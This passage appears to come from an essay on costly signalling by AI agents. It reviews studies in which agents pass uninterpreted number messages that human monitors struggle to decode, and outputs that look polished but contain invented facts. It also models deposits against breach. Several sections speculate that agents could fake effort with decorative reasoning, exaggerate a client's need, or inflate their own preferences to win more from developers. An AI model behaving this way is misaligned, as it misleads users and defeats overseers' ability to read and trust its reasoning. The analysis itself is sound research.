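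*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower channel. Before each round, some agents sent each other ten numbers of at most three digits, with no agreed meaning. The messages were far from random and often reused numbers from the payoffs. The receiving agent's actions depended on them, whereas random numbers that the researchers inserted had no such effect in single-round games. The study covered 26,880 games and four models.

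The messages tended to lower cooperation when the researchers had told one or both agents to be selfish, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied by model. A person monitoring the exchange could tell that the agents were sending messages, but would have trouble interpreting them or predicting their effects.

Neither study made messages costly. Affonso's 38 games include a signalling game, for which Affonso cites Spence's work on the job market. But Affonso groups it with games of risk and scores that group by how often models make risky or safe choices, which would not show whether different types of player sent different signals.

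A direct test on models could follow the 2022 human experiment that varied the cost of honest signals separately from the cost of faking them. The test would need unfamiliar labels and payoffs, because the models' training data probably includes discussion of Spence, and they could repeat his answer without working it out. If models sent honest signals only when faking was costly, that would show that they respond to the incentive, but not that they care about the points.

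### Work that only looks expensive

Agents also send signals through the work they deliver. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats high-quality output as a costly signal and argues that AI systems can dilute it with facsimiles, outputs that look just as good but are defective. For instance, a fluent report may contain invented facts. The user can then no longer rely on apparent quality and has to check the work. How hard this is depends on what she knows about the subject and about AI.

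Research has shown this happening with one kind of document, AI-written applications. Hila argues that it holds for AI output in general, but offers no experiment to support the claim. The claim is also too sweeping when the user can test the output. A program that only looks right will fail when the user runs it on examples with known answers, so passing is still good evidence of quality, however little effort the program took to write.

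Hila's remedy is verifiable disclosure, in which the AI system supplies material that makes its work easier to check. Suppose that one report in ten contains an error that would cost the user 50. Trusting a report without checking it costs her 5 on average, so she will not check if checking costs 8. If the agent attaches the passages it relied on and this reduces the cost of checking to 2, she will check. In economic models, honest sellers volunteer such evidence because buyers assume the worst about a seller who offers none. It is not known whether users of AI agents will be as suspicious.

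### Inflating a want to get a larger share

An agent that competes for something on its owner's behalf has a reason to exaggerate the owner's need. Suppose two agents compete for computing time, which a manager divides in proportion to the work each puts into its case. The full amount would be worth 10 to the first owner and 4 to the second. Each agent adds to its case until the next unit of work would cost its owner more than the extra computing time is worth.

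If a unit of work costs 1 for both, the first agent does about 2 units and the second about 0.8, so the first owner gets 71% of the time. If the second owner's computing costs only 0.3 per unit, his agent does more work than the other and he gets 57%, although he wants the time less. Cheap computing gives him the same advantage that free time gave the retired man in the queue. This result comes from a model with invented numbers, and it doesn't require either agent to lie.

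An agent could also fake the effort, like the animated hopper with the light box, by writing pages of visible reasoning that did not affect its offer. Or it could say that its client was desperate, which would take no effort. It is conjecture that agents will do these things to win a larger share. The experiments with personal assistants show a different failure, in which the agent undersold the user's time without any strategy.

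An agent might also exaggerate its own preferences. If a developer gave models more of whatever they seemed to want in preference tests, a model that benefited would have a reason to make its preferences look stronger. This is also conjecture. In the games described above, the models' choices had no effect outside the game, so the results are weak evidence of how models would behave if the developer were going to act on their choices.

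### Deposits forfeited on breach

Costs can also make an agent more trustworthy if the other side can verify them. Suppose a supplier's agent promises a delivery, and its owner puts down a deposit that he loses if the buyer proves a breach. He could gain 30 by breaking the promise. If buyers can prove 60% of breaches, cheating loses him 60% of the deposit on average, so a deposit above 50 deters him. An owner who keeps his promises gets the deposit back, just as a diner does when he turns up at the restaurant.

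AI agents may also break agreements by mistake. Suppose one owner's agent does so in 1% of contracts and another's in 5%. With a deposit of 60 and the same 60% chance that a breach is proved, the first owner expects to lose 0.36 per contract and the second 1.80. If buyers will pay 1 more for a contract backed by a deposit, only the first owner gains by offering one, so the deposit separates the two owners by differential cost.

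This calculation doesn't require the agent to care about money, or even to count it correctly. The owner decides whether to put up the deposit, and doing so gives him a reason to choose a reliable agent and test each new version before it trades. A penalty on the agent itself, such as a smaller token budget, would work only if the loss affected its choices, and the experiments with points and coins give little assurance that it would.

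The buyer still has to know that the money exists, that an independent party holds it, and that this party will judge fairly whether there was a breach. A deposit of 60 will not stop an owner who can make 500 from a single betrayal. The deterrent effect is a modelled result, and it is conjecture that deposits would make real AI agents more reliable.

A refundable deposit also shows only that the owner expects his agent to perform, not how much he wants the contract, since he expects to get nearly all of the deposit back. To show how much he wants it, he would have to pay something he loses even if the agent performs, and a rich owner could then outbid a poorer one who wanted the contract more.
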